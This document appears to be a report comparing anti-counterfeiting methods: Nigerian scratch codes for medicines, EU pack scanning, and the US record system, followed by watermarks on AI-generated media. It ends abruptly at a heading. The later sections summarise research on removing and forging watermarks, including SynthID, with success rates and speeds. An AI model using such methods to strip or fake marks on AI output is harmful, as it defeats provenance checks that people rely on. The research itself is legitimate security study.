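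The laboratory also found that three of the 42 confirmed samples fell moderately short of the quality standard. *Do anti-malarials in Africa meet quality standards?* raises the concern that the reply may give buyers a false sense of assurance, because Nigeria gives codes only to registered products but registration doesn't guarantee quality. In the whole study, 66 of the 260 samples failed the laboratory tests, and only nine of those were fakes or probable fakes. The other failures were mostly due to poor manufacture, which a code that confirms the maker can't detect.

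### How many buyers check

The service companies publish large totals. Global Anticorruption Blog reported in 2014 that Sproxil had taken two years to reach a million checks, another year to reach five million, and less than a year more to reach ten million. A commenter objected that the blog had simply accepted a company's figures. In Miller's *The rise of fake medicines in Africa*, mPedigree claims to have served more than 100 million people, a figure that also covers food and cosmetics. Even if these totals are accurate, they don't show what share of packs with codes buyers checked, because they leave out how many were sold.

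The companies' own estimates of that share are much less impressive. PharmaSecure's chief executive told Rosenberg that buyers checked a fraction of one percent of its labels in India and a few percent in Nigeria. Price may explain part of that gap, since India doesn't allow free texts. Gogo put Sproxil's rates between 10% and 30%. Rosenberg suggests that Sproxil's codes may do better because they are all digits, which are easier to type on a basic phone, and because more of them are on drugs for chronic diseases, where brand loyalty matters. Companies that sell the service have no obvious reason to understate its use, so the low figures are probably more trustworthy.

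Independent surveys have mostly asked people whether they have ever used the codes. In *The Potential of the m-Health Platform to Safeguard Public Health*, Adum, Ekwugha and Emmanuel analysed 389 questionnaires from Lagos. They found that 91% of respondents had heard of the scheme and 53% of those had used it before buying a medicine, which is about 48% of all respondents. This is consistent with PharmaSecure's figure of a few percent, because if half of all buyers had checked one purchase in twenty, they would have checked 2.5% of packs. The survey figure may also be too high for Nigeria as a whole, since Lagos is the country's largest city and people may overstate how careful they are.

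Bad experiences put some people off. Nearly 40% of the users in Lagos had had problems, mainly late or missing replies, and 67% of respondents did not think the scheme could work in Nigeria. The lead author had texted the code from a pack of Lonart in January 2014 and was still waiting for an answer when the paper went to press. About 7% of respondents could not write a text message. A Lagos pharmacist suggested to Rotinwa that some Nigerians do not check because they distrust medicines so much that they see no point.

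A more recent survey suggests that checking by phone is still unusual. In *A framework for enhancing pharmaceutical integrity and patient safety*, only 2.4% of buyers used technology such as QR codes to check a medicine, while 54.7% looked at the manufacturing or expiry date and 32.4% trusted the pharmacy. The survey did not deal specifically with Nigeria's scratch codes, but its results resemble the earlier finding that buyers rely mostly on the date.

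People who do check have to decide what a failed check means. Nana Nwachukwu, a lawyer in Abuja, texted the code from a pack of malaria drugs three times, and each time the service failed to confirm it. When she went back to the pharmacy, the pharmacist blamed a network error and insisted that the drugs were real. Rotinwa does not report who was right. Three failures in a row are a reason not to take the medicine, but network faults were common, so the pharmacist's excuse was plausible.

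*Mobile authentication service in Nigeria* (Oyetunde, Ogidan and colleagues, 2019) describes pharmacists' complaints that missing or wrong replies made honest pharmacies look like sellers of fakes. The team surveyed 326 community pharmacists, and 53% were keen to use the scheme. Three of the five service companies answered the team's questions by email, blaming phone network failures, power cuts and customers' trouble with text messages.

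One-use codes can cause false alarms even when the phone network works well. Under NAFDAC's guidelines, both pharmacists and the public are supposed to scratch off the code and text it before purchase. If the pharmacist checks a genuine pack first, the customer's text should bring a warning. In a survey by Oyetunde and colleagues, 46% of pharmacists said they would check every medicine before dispensing it. A server that accepted repeat checks would prevent these false alarms, but it would also accept copied codes. mPedigree told Miller that it has ways for people other than consumers to check a pack without tampering with it, which would solve the problem if pharmacies used them.

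### The scheme in 2026

Nigerians can still check medicines by texting scratch-off codes. Prime Progress, in *Nigeria's digital fight against deadly fake drugs*, describes the codes as the most common method available for detecting fake medicines. But PLAC, a Nigerian policy group, reports a legislative motion in which a member named Benson linked the scheme's decline among over-the-counter drugs and infant syrups to reduced publicity.

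NAFDAC now also promotes a check that uses a drug's registration number. On 3 December 2026, it urged buyers to type the number from a pack into its website and compare the details that appear, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Every genuine box of a product carries the same number, so it can't identify an individual pack. Ogunsakin (2026) stated this limitation in the headline of an October article in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, *A NAFDAC number doesn't automatically mean a drug is genuine*.

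The website can catch crude fakes. Gabel and colleagues classed four medicines as clearly falsified. Three carried registration numbers that were not in NAFDAC's online drug database, and the fourth carried a different product's number. But in September 2023 the database also lacked the numbers on 146 of the 245 samples that had one, and most of those 146 passed the laboratory tests. NAFDAC was still adding entries at the time, so the website may now give fewer false alarms. But it cannot detect fakes that copy the name, maker and current registration number from a genuine box, no matter how many there are.

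## Serial numbers scanned at the pharmacy, from 2011

European pharmacists scan a code on each pack of prescription medicine and cancel it as they hand the pack over. Like Nigeria's scratch-off codes, the code refers to an entry in a database, but the law requires pharmacy staff to check it instead of leaving that to buyers, few of whom do it. The EU adopted the Falsified Medicines Directive (2011/62/EU) in June 2011 to keep fakes out of licensed pharmacies and the wholesalers that supply them, and the rules on codes and seals took effect on 9 February 2019. The United States passed its own law in 2013, which relies mainly on records that each seller passes to the next buyer.

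### One pack in the European system

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) requires the code to contain a product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the batch number and the expiry date, plus a national number in some countries. The maker prints all this as a small square bar code and, unless the pack is tiny, also prints the product code and serial number in ordinary characters. The serial numbers must be random enough that the chance of guessing one is below 1 in 10,000. Each pack also needs a seal or similar device that shows whether anyone has opened it.

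The company that holds the product's licence must have the codes uploaded before the pack goes on sale. National databases store the serial numbers for their own markets, and a central hub connects them. If a pharmacist in Portugal scans a pack meant for Spain, the Portuguese database won't find the number and will send the query through the hub to the Spanish one. A database must answer at least 95% of queries in under 300 milliseconds, not counting delays from the internet connection.

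If the number is on record and active, the pharmacist cancels it and supplies the medicine. Any later attempt to verify the same number fails and triggers an on-screen alert, which the system also records as a potential falsification. The pharmacist must then withhold the pack and inform the authorities.

Checking a number does not cancel it, so a wholesaler or pharmacist can check a pack as often as necessary before the sale. This avoids the false alarms that Nigeria's one-use codes could cause. A pharmacy can also reverse a cancellation within ten days if the pack hasn't left the premises. Only users whose identity and role the operators have verified can query the databases, so counterfeiters can't test guessed numbers and patients can't check their own packs.

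Wholesalers have lighter duties. They must verify packs that customers return and packs bought from anyone other than the maker, the licence holder or a wholesaler under contract to the licence holder.

### Why compulsory scanning changes the odds

Pharmacists in Europe normally cancel a pack's number at the sale, so the number on an empty box is of little use to a counterfeiter, unlike a scratch-off code that nobody has texted. To get active numbers, a counterfeiter has to copy them from packs that nobody has dispensed yet, and most of those packs will also reach a pharmacist. The second pack scanned with the same number sets off the alert, even if the two pharmacies are in different countries.

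Suppose 1,000 fake packs reach pharmacies, and pharmacists cancel 90% of the packs they dispense, which was about the European average in December 2025. The results depend on where the counterfeiter got the numbers:

| Numbers on the 1,000 fakes | Fakes that pass a scan | Fakes that set off an alert | Genuine packs that set off an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active number on every pack | 1 | 899 | 0 |
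| 1,000 numbers from packs already dispensed | 90 | 810 | 0 |
| 1,000 numbers copied from packs still on sale | 495 | 405 | 405 |
| 1,000 numbers from stolen packs kept off the market | 900 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, pharmacies dispense another 100 fakes without scanning them. The third row assumes that a fake is as likely to reach the counter before the genuine pack with the same serial number as after it. The fourth row is best for the counterfeiter, but it requires a stolen pack for every fake, and the system can flag stolen packs once the owner reports the theft.

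If the counterfeiter instead spread 100 active numbers over the 1,000 fakes, about 100 would pass and about 800 would set off alerts. The same trick with scratch codes would probably raise no alarm if only 1% of buyers checked.

### False alerts

All of this assumes that pharmacists act on alerts. That would have been impractical in the first months, because about 6% of all scans set one off (Courtney, 2020, *FMD alerts in 2020*). Some manufacturers had not uploaded their serial numbers. Some pharmacy software changed capital letters to lower case or misread dates, so genuine numbers did not match their entries.

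The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), which runs the system, put the false-alert rate at 3% in July 2019 (Brennan, 2019, *40% of Manufacturers Fail to Connect to EU Medicines Verification System*). EMVO warned that up to 2,000 products might run short if pharmacists held back every pack with an alert. It proposed that they keep dispensing packs that triggered false alerts until the overall alert rate fell below 0.05%. But pharmacists can't easily tell a false alert from a true one. During these "stabilisation periods", which countries extended several times, pharmacists could dispense a pack despite an alert after looking carefully at the packaging, so they relied on visual inspection, as the buyers of artesunate had.

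Some countries let pharmacists dispense packs that raised alerts for longer than others did. In Belgium, a pharmacist could still supply a pack while the national operator assessed the alert, according to *Falsified Medicines Directive end of transition period and beginning of monitoring activities*, from the Belgian medicines regulator, FAMHP. Ireland ended its "use and learn" period in May 2022, and since then pharmacists have had to hold back the pack until someone finds the cause of the alert and rules out a fake. As of March 2024, six member states still allowed pharmacists to dispense packs that raised alerts.

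Mac Namee reported in *FMD in Ireland* that by 2023 the Irish rate was about one alert per 2,000 packs scanned. The largest group of avoidable alerts came from packs that pharmacies had borrowed from another pharmacy or a hospital. The lender had already cancelled the pack's serial number, so the borrower's scan produced the same alert as a copied pack would. Some staff also scanned packs in the wrong mode, which either left a number active or cancelled it too early.

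The average European alert rate fell to 0.08% in December 2025, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation from the operator. At that rate, the system's roughly 14 billion transactions a year would still produce about 11 million alerts. The rate is much lower in Finland, where Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish system, reported about one alert per 10,000 checks (0.01%) in 2025.

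These rates matter because fakes are rare. Suppose one pack in a million is fake and every fake sets off an alert. There would be about 30,000 false alerts for each true one at the 2019 rate of 3%, 800 at 0.08%, and 100 at the Finnish rate. At any of these rates, a pharmacist could work for years without seeing a true alert.

Some pharmacists responded by not scanning. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) found that in September 2023 dispensers had illegally failed to cancel 26% of the packs with safety features. Some pharmacists admitted this and said that the alerts delayed their work and annoyed patients. By December 2025 the share had fallen to about 10%. False alerts led staff to expect errors and some to skip scans, and each skipped scan left an active serial number that a counterfeiter could use.

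### How many fakes the scans have found

Early checks found few fakes. Estonia made almost 20 million checks in 2019 and found none, while its pharmacies and wholesalers were getting around 2,000 false alerts a week, according to Securing Industry's *Estonia says drug verification system found no fakes last year*. The UK, then still in the system, found none in nearly 45 million dispensed packs, though its regulator identified a small number of fakes in the legal supply chain over that period by other means. The system caught a fake version of the cancer drug Avastin in the Netherlands a few months after the launch.

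The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees drugs licensed for the whole EU, recorded 11 confirmed cases of falsification between 2019 and 2024. It had recorded 30 potential cases from 2011 to 2016, but potential and confirmed cases aren't comparable, and nobody monitored fakes consistently before the new rules. The European Commission concluded that it could not yet measure the system's effect. It believes the rules make it harder to get illegal products into pharmacies, which is plausible. But all the national authorities that answered its consultant's survey thought their supply chains were already safe before the rules, so a small number of fakes is weak evidence that scanning keeps them out.

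### The American system of passing records

Under the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies pass on information about each sale. The final stage of the law requires them to exchange these records electronically for each pack. Packs carry serial numbers, but no national database cancels them when a patient receives the medicine. Pharmacies have to verify numbers when they investigate a suspicious product, but they don't have to scan every pack they dispense.

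Congress set November 2023 as the start of the final stage. The FDA, the US drug regulator, first allowed a "stabilization period" until 27 November 2024, according to its *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024). In June 2024, after hearing from small pharmacies in particular, it gave those with 25 or fewer full-time employees until late 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement* reported.

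According to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, the agency extended that exemption in August 2026 by another year, to 27 November 2027, to allow time for an assessment of small pharmacies and a public meeting. The FDA counts only pharmacists and pharmacy technicians towards the limit of 25, across the whole company that owns the pharmacy. Other companies must comply or apply for a waiver. Thirteen years after the law passed, small American pharmacies can still lawfully sell medicine without the electronic record for each pack.

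The two systems also differ in who supplies the evidence. A European pharmacist checks the pack against information that the licence holder uploaded and that a dishonest wholesaler cannot change. An American pharmacist gets the history from the seller, who may have a reason to lie.

### Refilled bottles of Gilead's HIV medicines

Gilead, an American drug company, makes the HIV medicines Biktarvy and Descovy, which cost thousands of dollars a bottle. In a lawsuit made public in January 2022, it alleged that unauthorised distributors had sold pharmacies more than 85,000 counterfeit bottles, worth over $250 million, over two years.

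Many of these were genuine Gilead bottles that someone had refilled and resealed. Some contained an antipsychotic drug instead of the HIV medicine. American prosecutors have described the wider trade that supplied such bottles, in which dealers bought HIV medicines from patients and sold them back to wholesalers. Because the bottle was real and the label often was too, the counterfeiters had no hologram or printing to imitate and needed just a convincing seal and tablets to put inside.

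The law already required sellers to provide a history of earlier sales, so the suppliers also forged histories that traced the bottles back to Gilead. At the time, these histories could be on paper and only had to identify the batch. A pharmacy that asked for the required documents received ones that looked correct.

The fraud was exposed when patients and pharmacists complained of finding the wrong tablets in sealed bottles. Gilead could then show that the histories were false because it knew which distributors it had sold to. No check made before the bottles were opened had caught the fraud, and some patients found out only after taking the wrong drug.

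Electronic records for each pack would make this fraud harder, because a forger would have to match a particular serial number to a false chain of sales. But a refilled bottle carries a genuine serial number, so checking the number with Gilead would not expose the fraud. A European scan probably would, if a pharmacist had cancelled the number when the first patient received the bottle. The scan would not detect a bottle that thieves had emptied and refilled before anyone dispensed it, unless the owner had reported the theft or someone noticed the damaged seal.

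### Ozempic with real numbers

Ozempic is an injection pen for diabetes that many people use to lose weight, and demand for it exceeded supply. In October 2023 regulators found fake pens with German labels at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. Their packs carried batch numbers, bar codes and serial numbers from genuine Ozempic packs, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EMA alerts EU patients and healthcare professionals to reports of falsified Ozempic* (2023).

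When staff scanned the packs, the system showed the serial numbers as inactive, which exposed the fakes. The French regulator ANSM's *L’EMA alerte sur la circulation de stylos Ozempic falsifiés* (2023) explains that the codes had already been cancelled. The numbers most likely came from packs that pharmacies had already dispensed (the second row of the table above), though neither regulator says how the counterfeiters got them.

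The fakes had passed through wholesalers in Austria and Germany before a scan stopped them. Those countries' regulators found that the wholesalers had not followed required procedures, including security measures. Some pens went on to two wholesalers in Britain, which no longer used the European database. The British regulator's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (MHRA, 2023) notes that the packaging appeared authentic, although the pens inside differed substantially from genuine ones. The regulator traced and recalled every affected pen in the UK, and none had reached a patient there. EMA had no evidence that any licensed pharmacy in the EU had dispensed one.

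EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* reported that a laboratory in the European network for official medicines testing had found insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin, in suspected fake batches of Ozempic instead of the drug on the label. Someone who injected it for weight loss could have suffered a severe drop in blood sugar.

In the United States, a counterfeit got further into the legal trade. In December 2023 the FDA announced that it had seized thousands of units of fake Ozempic from the legitimate supply chain. It told pharmacies not to sell packs with batch number NAR0074 and a particular serial number. Examination of the seized packs, not a routine scan at the counter, established that the needles, pen labels, leaflets and cartons were counterfeit. If all the fakes shared that serial number, scans at European pharmacies would have rejected every one except possibly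 the first.

Outside licensed pharmacies, the counterfeiters didn't need serial numbers. Interaksyon's *How fake Ozempic batch numbers help criminal groups spread dangerous drugs* (2024) describes a Reuters investigation that found fake Ozempic with the same real batch number in at least ten countries. Novo Nordisk, the maker, had used that number for packs bound for Egypt. As with Guilin's bar code, one genuine box was enough to copy. Buyers with no access to a database can search online for warnings about the batch, as Interaksyon's *Factbox* suggests, but that works only after somebody has reported the fake. They can also look for physical defects. Novo Nordisk has said that a pen is counterfeit if its scale extends when the user sets the dose.

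### What the scanning depends on

The European system covers a closed set of pharmacies and wholesalers known to its operators, with more than 145,000 connected users. Most of the fakes that authorities detect are outside that set, often on unauthorised websites, where nobody scans the packs. Licensed online pharmacies display a common EU logo, but buyers have to know to look for it. Medicines can also re-enter the legal trade. The European Commission cites a colon-cancer medicine that thieves took from hospitals, tampered with and sold to wholesalers under false credentials.

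Far more packs were checked when checking was compulsory. The highest estimate for scratch codes was 30%, while European pharmacists, who had to check, were cancelling about three-quarters of packs even when false alerts were a common complaint. The EU's later rules for AI output require companies to mark it but do not require recipients to check it. A duty on pharmacists still needs enforcement, though, since 26% of packs went uncancelled. In 2019 a quarter of pharmacies, wholesalers and other users had not connected to the system, and EMVO had to ask national authorities to start inspections.

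The shared database depends on every manufacturer uploading correct data on time, since one missing batch can produce an alert for every pack in it. Manufacturers pay for the system and non-profit organisations manage it, but two software companies operate it under contracts that don't guarantee quick changes. National authorities can't immediately see a pack's full history once it has crossed a border, although the regulation calls for a complete record. Greece joined only in 2025 and Italy in 2026 because both already had national systems and the EU gave them extra time.

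Scanning takes staff time. This matters most in hospitals, where pharmacists regard scanning each pack separately as an excessive burden. In 2018, an expert group of the member states proposed a single code for a whole consignment. The regulation already lets hospitals cancel numbers at any time while they hold the packs, and Irish hospitals generally do so on delivery. This saves work at the bedside, but a pack may then sit on a shelf for months with a cancelled number. If someone swaps its contents during that time, only the seal will show it. The EU does not mandate a design for the seal, and the European Commission found that the lack of precise requirements can make it less effective.

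## Invisible watermarks in sound, images and video, from 2000

A watermark is part of the content, unlike a scanned serial number, which refers to an entry in a database, so anyone with a detector can look for it. In 2000 the music industry planned to build watermark detectors into music players. Researchers defeated its watermarks in about three weeks, and the weakness they found still limits how AI companies can use watermarks in images, sound and video.

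### The SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of music companies that wanted to stop people from pirating songs by copying them from CDs, compressing them into small files and sharing them online. SDMI published little about its plans, but outsiders worked out the general idea. Record companies would hide two signals in each song, one that survived compression and one that compression destroyed. A player that found only the first would refuse to play the song, since somebody had probably compressed it.

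In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to break four of its watermarks and two related technologies. For each watermark, entrants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. They had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded. SDMI did not explain how the marks worked, but entrants could check on its website whether an attempt had succeeded.

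A group led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, defeated all four watermarks, according to *Reading Between the Lines* by Craver, McGregor and colleagues. The group started by comparing the two versions of the first song. One scheme hid faint echoes in the music, with delays that changed fifty times a second in a repeating pattern. The group beat it before understanding the echoes, by measuring how the marking had changed the first song and reversing that change in the other. Another scheme added short bursts around one pitch, and shifting the pitch of the whole song slightly hid them from the detector. The group defeated a third scheme by making tiny changes to the song's speed, and the last by filling in gaps that the marking had cut in the sound.

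Keeping the methods secret had helped SDMI very little. Once the group knew about the echoes, it found what appeared to be the same scheme in a published patent. One of the related technologies, a short extra track that would let players recognise an approved CD, seemed to carry only 16 bits of information. That allows 65,536 different tracks, few enough to fit on one CD.

People disagreed about whether the altered songs still sounded good enough. SDMI's expert listeners accepted both of the group's attacks on the single-pitch mark, and the group was confident it could refine its other attacks.

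SDMI had offered a small payment to entrants who succeeded and signed a confidentiality agreement. The researchers turned it down so they could publish. In April 2001, before a planned presentation in Pittsburgh, SDMI's lawyer warned them that disclosing their findings could expose them to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported. They presented the paper that August at a security conference in Washington, according to IT World Canada.

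### A detector in every player

The challenge website was an oracle, but it was open for only three weeks. If SDMI had carried out its plan, every player sold would also have been an oracle, because its owner could see whether it accepted an altered song. The owner could repeat the test at home as often as necessary, and nobody else would see the attempts. The companies behind Nigeria's scratch codes log every text, and Europe's medicine databases admit only verified users, but a manufacturer can't log or restrict tests on a player it has sold. An attacker could also take the player apart and study the detector.

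Craver and colleagues pointed out that SDMI had given entrants less information than a real music pirate would have. The rules also excluded an attack that real pirates could use, which was to leave the sturdy signal in place and repair the delicate one after compressing the song, so that it passed as an untouched copy. A watermark designed only to resist removal would not prevent this kind of forgery.

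AI companies mostly avoid this problem by running detectors on their own servers, where they can limit queries. Google at first let only selected testers use its image detector, but the public can now check pictures through its Gemini app.

### Training an encoder and a decoder

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the watermark that Google puts on its AI-generated pictures. It has two parts, both neural networks that engineers train together. The encoder takes a finished picture and makes changes too small to notice. The decoder takes any picture and gives a score for how likely it is to carry the mark. Let *x* be a picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder, and τ a randomly chosen edit such as a crop. Training adjusts *f* and *g* to minimise the average of

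ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), marked) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), unmarked), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, *d* measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference the engineers allow. Because the decoder receives only edited pictures during training, the two networks learn signals that survive those edits, whereas SDMI's engineers designed their echoes by hand.

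The designers have to balance invisibility, robustness and the amount of information in the mark. A larger ε makes the mark easier to find after editing but also easier to see. More information means that each bit has a weaker signal. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners stores 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, and after harsh edits the decoder still reads 98.07% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, the share of pictures with every bit correct would be

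0.9807^136 ≈ 7%.

The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in the most damaged pictures. Still, a company that wants to read a full ID number needs spare bits to correct errors. SynthID therefore tests for a mark separately from reading the number, so a damaged picture can still test positive.

To set the threshold for a positive result, Gowal and colleagues suggest comparing a suspect picture's score with the scores of *n* pictures known to be unmarked. If *m* of those score at least as high as the suspect, then

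*p* = (1 + *m*) / (*n* + 1).

If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being tested, *p* is 0.0005. A detector that flags pictures only when *p* is 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most one unmarked picture in a thousand, provided that the comparison pictures resemble those it is used on. A forged picture breaks that condition, because someone has altered it to score highly.

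Visible labels need none of this, but people erase them quickly, as they did with the marks on OpenAI's Sora 2 videos in October 2025. OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL-E 2, put a row of coloured squares on its pictures, and OpenAI told users on its help page that they were allowed to remove it.

### Marks placed during generation

Other schemes add the mark while the model is making the picture. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Tree-Ring, a scheme from 2023, puts a pattern of rings in the starting noise. A detector runs the process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. Gaussian Shading stores a string of bits in the starting noise. Stable Signature instead adjusts the part of the model that produces the final pixels, so everything the model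 makes carries the mark.

A mark in the starting noise affects the whole picture, rather than being added to a finished one, and it survives blurring and compression well. It need not lower the quality of any single picture, although it can make a model's pictures less varied. It also leaves an attacker no unmarked version of the same picture for comparison. SynthID does create both versions, though only inside Google's systems, and anyone who obtained them would have the kind of material that SDMI gave its entrants.

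Google accepted that risk for practical reasons. It has many generators and keeps replacing them, and a mark added at the end works with any model, while a mark planted during generation would tie the detector to a particular one. Running a diffusion model backwards also takes a lot of computation, and Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check pictures far more often than generators make them.

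### What SynthID survives

By October 2025, Google had put SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the partner version, against seven other ways of marking finished pictures. They applied 30 common edits to 10,000 photographs and set each detector's false-positive rate to 0.1%, averaged over the harshest settings of the edits. The table includes the rivals WAM, which came second overall, and StegaStamp, an older scheme.

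| Edits to the marked picture | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 72.5% |
| All 30 types, harshest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 66.7% |
| Rotation and other spatial changes, harshest setting | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 15.5% |
| Several edits combined, harshest setting | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 27.5% |

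At the harshest settings overall, SynthID-O missed 28 marked pictures in 10,000 and WAM missed 1,663. People also looked for visible flaws in 1,000 AI-generated pictures, some marked and some not. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws, and StegaStamp, whose marks resisted noise and blurring very well, added the most. Google designed and ran these tests on its own product, but the rival models are public, so other researchers can repeat that part of the comparison.

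After the US senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital in June 2026, a fake picture of him circulated. People shared it as screenshots across several platforms, and its SynthID watermark was still there, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Screenshots are casual handling, though, and a hoaxer who knew about the watermark could have tried to remove it first.

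None of the 30 edits was an attempt to defeat the SynthID watermark. Gowal and colleagues consider such attempts separately. They think perfect security is impossible, so they aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive for anyone without access to the system's internal files.

### Removal without an oracle

Felten's group could check its results on SDMI's website, but the best-known recent attacks on image watermarks work without access to a detector. UnMarker, which Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published in 2025, changes how a picture's detail is spread between coarse shapes and fine texture, where watermarks tend to be hidden. The attacker needs the marked picture and a powerful graphics card, but no key or knowledge of the scheme.

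Tests of UnMarker give very different results. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* tried it on 150 pictures marked with PRC, which hides a code in the starting noise. UnMarker removed the mark from all 150 and kept every picture within the study's limit for visible change. But *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a decoder could still read 91% of PRC's bits correctly after UnMarker. The first study recorded whether the detector found the mark, while the second counted correct bits, which may explain part of the gap. The settings also matter. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that UnMarker works much better on Tree-Ring if the attacker also crops the picture slightly, which leaves only 18% of marks detectable.

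UnMarker is slow and visibly damages pictures. Cao and colleagues measured more than 700 seconds per picture, while *DeMark* (2026), which presents another attack that needs no detector, reports up to five minutes. UnMarker's pictures averaged 3.02 on a combined quality score, compared with 3.93 for Cao and colleagues' own attack, the best they tested.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* also found that an attacker may not need a special tool. It passed marked pictures through GPT-4o and FLUX, two general image generators that accept a picture as input. GPT-4o left 56% of Tree-Ring marks detectable, removing more than UnMarker did without cropping but fewer than UnMarker did with cropping. Anyone who can use a chatbot can do the same. However, OpenAI has added SynthID to its image output since May 2026, according to The Next Web, so sending a picture through its generator should now replace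 the old mark with a new one. To get an unmarked picture, an attacker would need a generator that adds no marks.

### MarkNull

MarkNull breaks the link between a finished picture and the noise it started from, which schemes like Tree-Ring need for detection. It does this by altering the picture's internal description in a diffusion model. It also moves the picture closer to what an unmarked model would produce, which weakens marks added after generation. The attacker needs a public diffusion model similar to the one that made the picture, but no detector, key or knowledge of the scheme.

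Cao and colleagues tested the attack on nine schemes. For the eight that store a string of bits, the share that a decoder read correctly fell from 99.8% to 53.1% on average, where guessing would give 50%. That average slightly overstates the attack's success, because shares of about 42% for two schemes offset others as high as 65%. A share below 50% means that the attack flipped some of the bits instead of scrambling them. The eight shares differed from 50% by about seven percentage points on average, so some marks may have left a faint trace. Tree-Ring, the ninth scheme, stores no bits, and detectors still found it in 43% of the pictures.

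The team also attacked SynthID on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator and asked the Gemini app whether each one still had the mark. Eight of the nine attacks, including MarkNull and UnMarker, removed it from all 20. The ninth, which rebuilds the image with a simple compression network, failed on every picture. Gowal and colleagues had specifically prepared SynthID for attacks of that type. An attack that works only 86% of the time would still succeed on all 20 pictures about one time in 20, so the test can't show that removal always works. But it is strong evidence that the mark Google uses does not withstand a determined individual.

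The loss of quality was modest. A gentler version of MarkNull defeated SynthID while typically changing pixels by 14 brightness levels out of 255. Cao and colleagues say their attack causes no perceptible damage, but their scores come from automated measures, which Gowal and colleagues found miss flaws that people see.

A faster version also removed SynthID from all 20 pictures. It takes half a second per picture on one professional graphics card, so one card could process about 170,000 pictures a day. If that result holds for larger samples, removal is already practical on a large scale, which is what Google was trying to prevent. Cao and colleagues have published their code and said they would report the weakness to Google.

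MarkNull also removed watermarks from video. On short clips with two kinds of watermark, it cut the share of correct bits from 100% to 47% and 50%, while the quality score fell from 0.66 to 0.57 and from 0.62 to 0.55. UnMarker left about 81% of the bits correct and lowered the quality more. The clips had only 16 small frames, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a film would look after the attack. Researchers have studied watermarks in sound and video less than those in pictures, but Gowal and colleagues expect their conclusions about security to apply to sound as well.

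### Covering one mark with another

Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, removed marks by adding new ones. Marking a picture and removing a mark are similar problems, since both need a small change that shifts a detector's result. The attacker needs a watermarking tool, which developers often release for free, but no key or detector. To choose a tool, they trained a classifier to recognise which of eight schemes marked a picture. It was right for 95% of pictures like those in its training data and 88% of others.

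When the whole procedure was automated, detection fell to between 3% and 5% for Pixel Seal, Video Seal and Stable Signature, 22% for StegaStamp, 46% for ZoDiac, 86% for WAM and 99% for RoSteALS. The attack still made the messages stored by WAM and RoSteALS unreadable, so those marks no longer identified their owner. Using the same tool twice did less than half as much visible damage as the strongest older attacks in the comparison.

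For schemes that mark finished pictures, the best tool for overwriting a mark was usually the one that had made it. Overwriting suits someone who wants to claim another person's work, because the new message can be read afterwards and the old one usually can't. It is less useful to someone who wants an AI picture to pass as a photograph, because the picture still carries a mark of the same type, and a detector that looks for the type rather than a particular message should still find it. SynthID was not among the eight schemes, and Google doesn't release its encoder, so an outsider could not easily repeat this attack on it.

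### Copying a mark onto a genuine picture

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and shown how to strip the mark from AI pictures or insert it into others. Google said this was untrue. Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, answers "Kind of, but not really." The dispute is partly about how SynthID's signal varies. Gowal and colleagues trained the encoder to fit each mark to its picture, so that a pattern taken from one picture would not work on another. If outsiders could insert a convincing mark into any photograph, that protection would have failed.

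Researchers have shown this kind of forgery on other schemes. Souček and colleagues needed only one marked picture to forge the type of mark that software adds to finished images. Müller and colleagues did the same for marks in the starting noise. Their attack uses a public diffusion model to estimate the noise behind the marked picture, then adjusts a clean picture until its estimated noise matches. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* tested this attack on 100 pictures per scheme. At a 1% false-positive rate, detectors accepted 73% of the forgeries for Tree-Ring and all of them for Gaussian Shading, RingID and ZoDiac. The attack damages pictures somewhat. When Cao and colleagues used the same method to remove marks, the resulting pictures scored 3.14 for quality, slightly better than UnMarker's.

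Forgery can do more harm than removal if people trust the mark, because it can discredit a real photograph. To limit forgery, Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company also store a fingerprint of each picture it marks, and accept a mark as genuine only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. A forged mark on somebody else's photograph would fail that test. But the company has to keep fingerprints of everything it generates, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows. Gowal and colleagues suggest deleting fingerprints after a set time, which would leave older pictures unprotected.

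### Designs that resist removal and forgery

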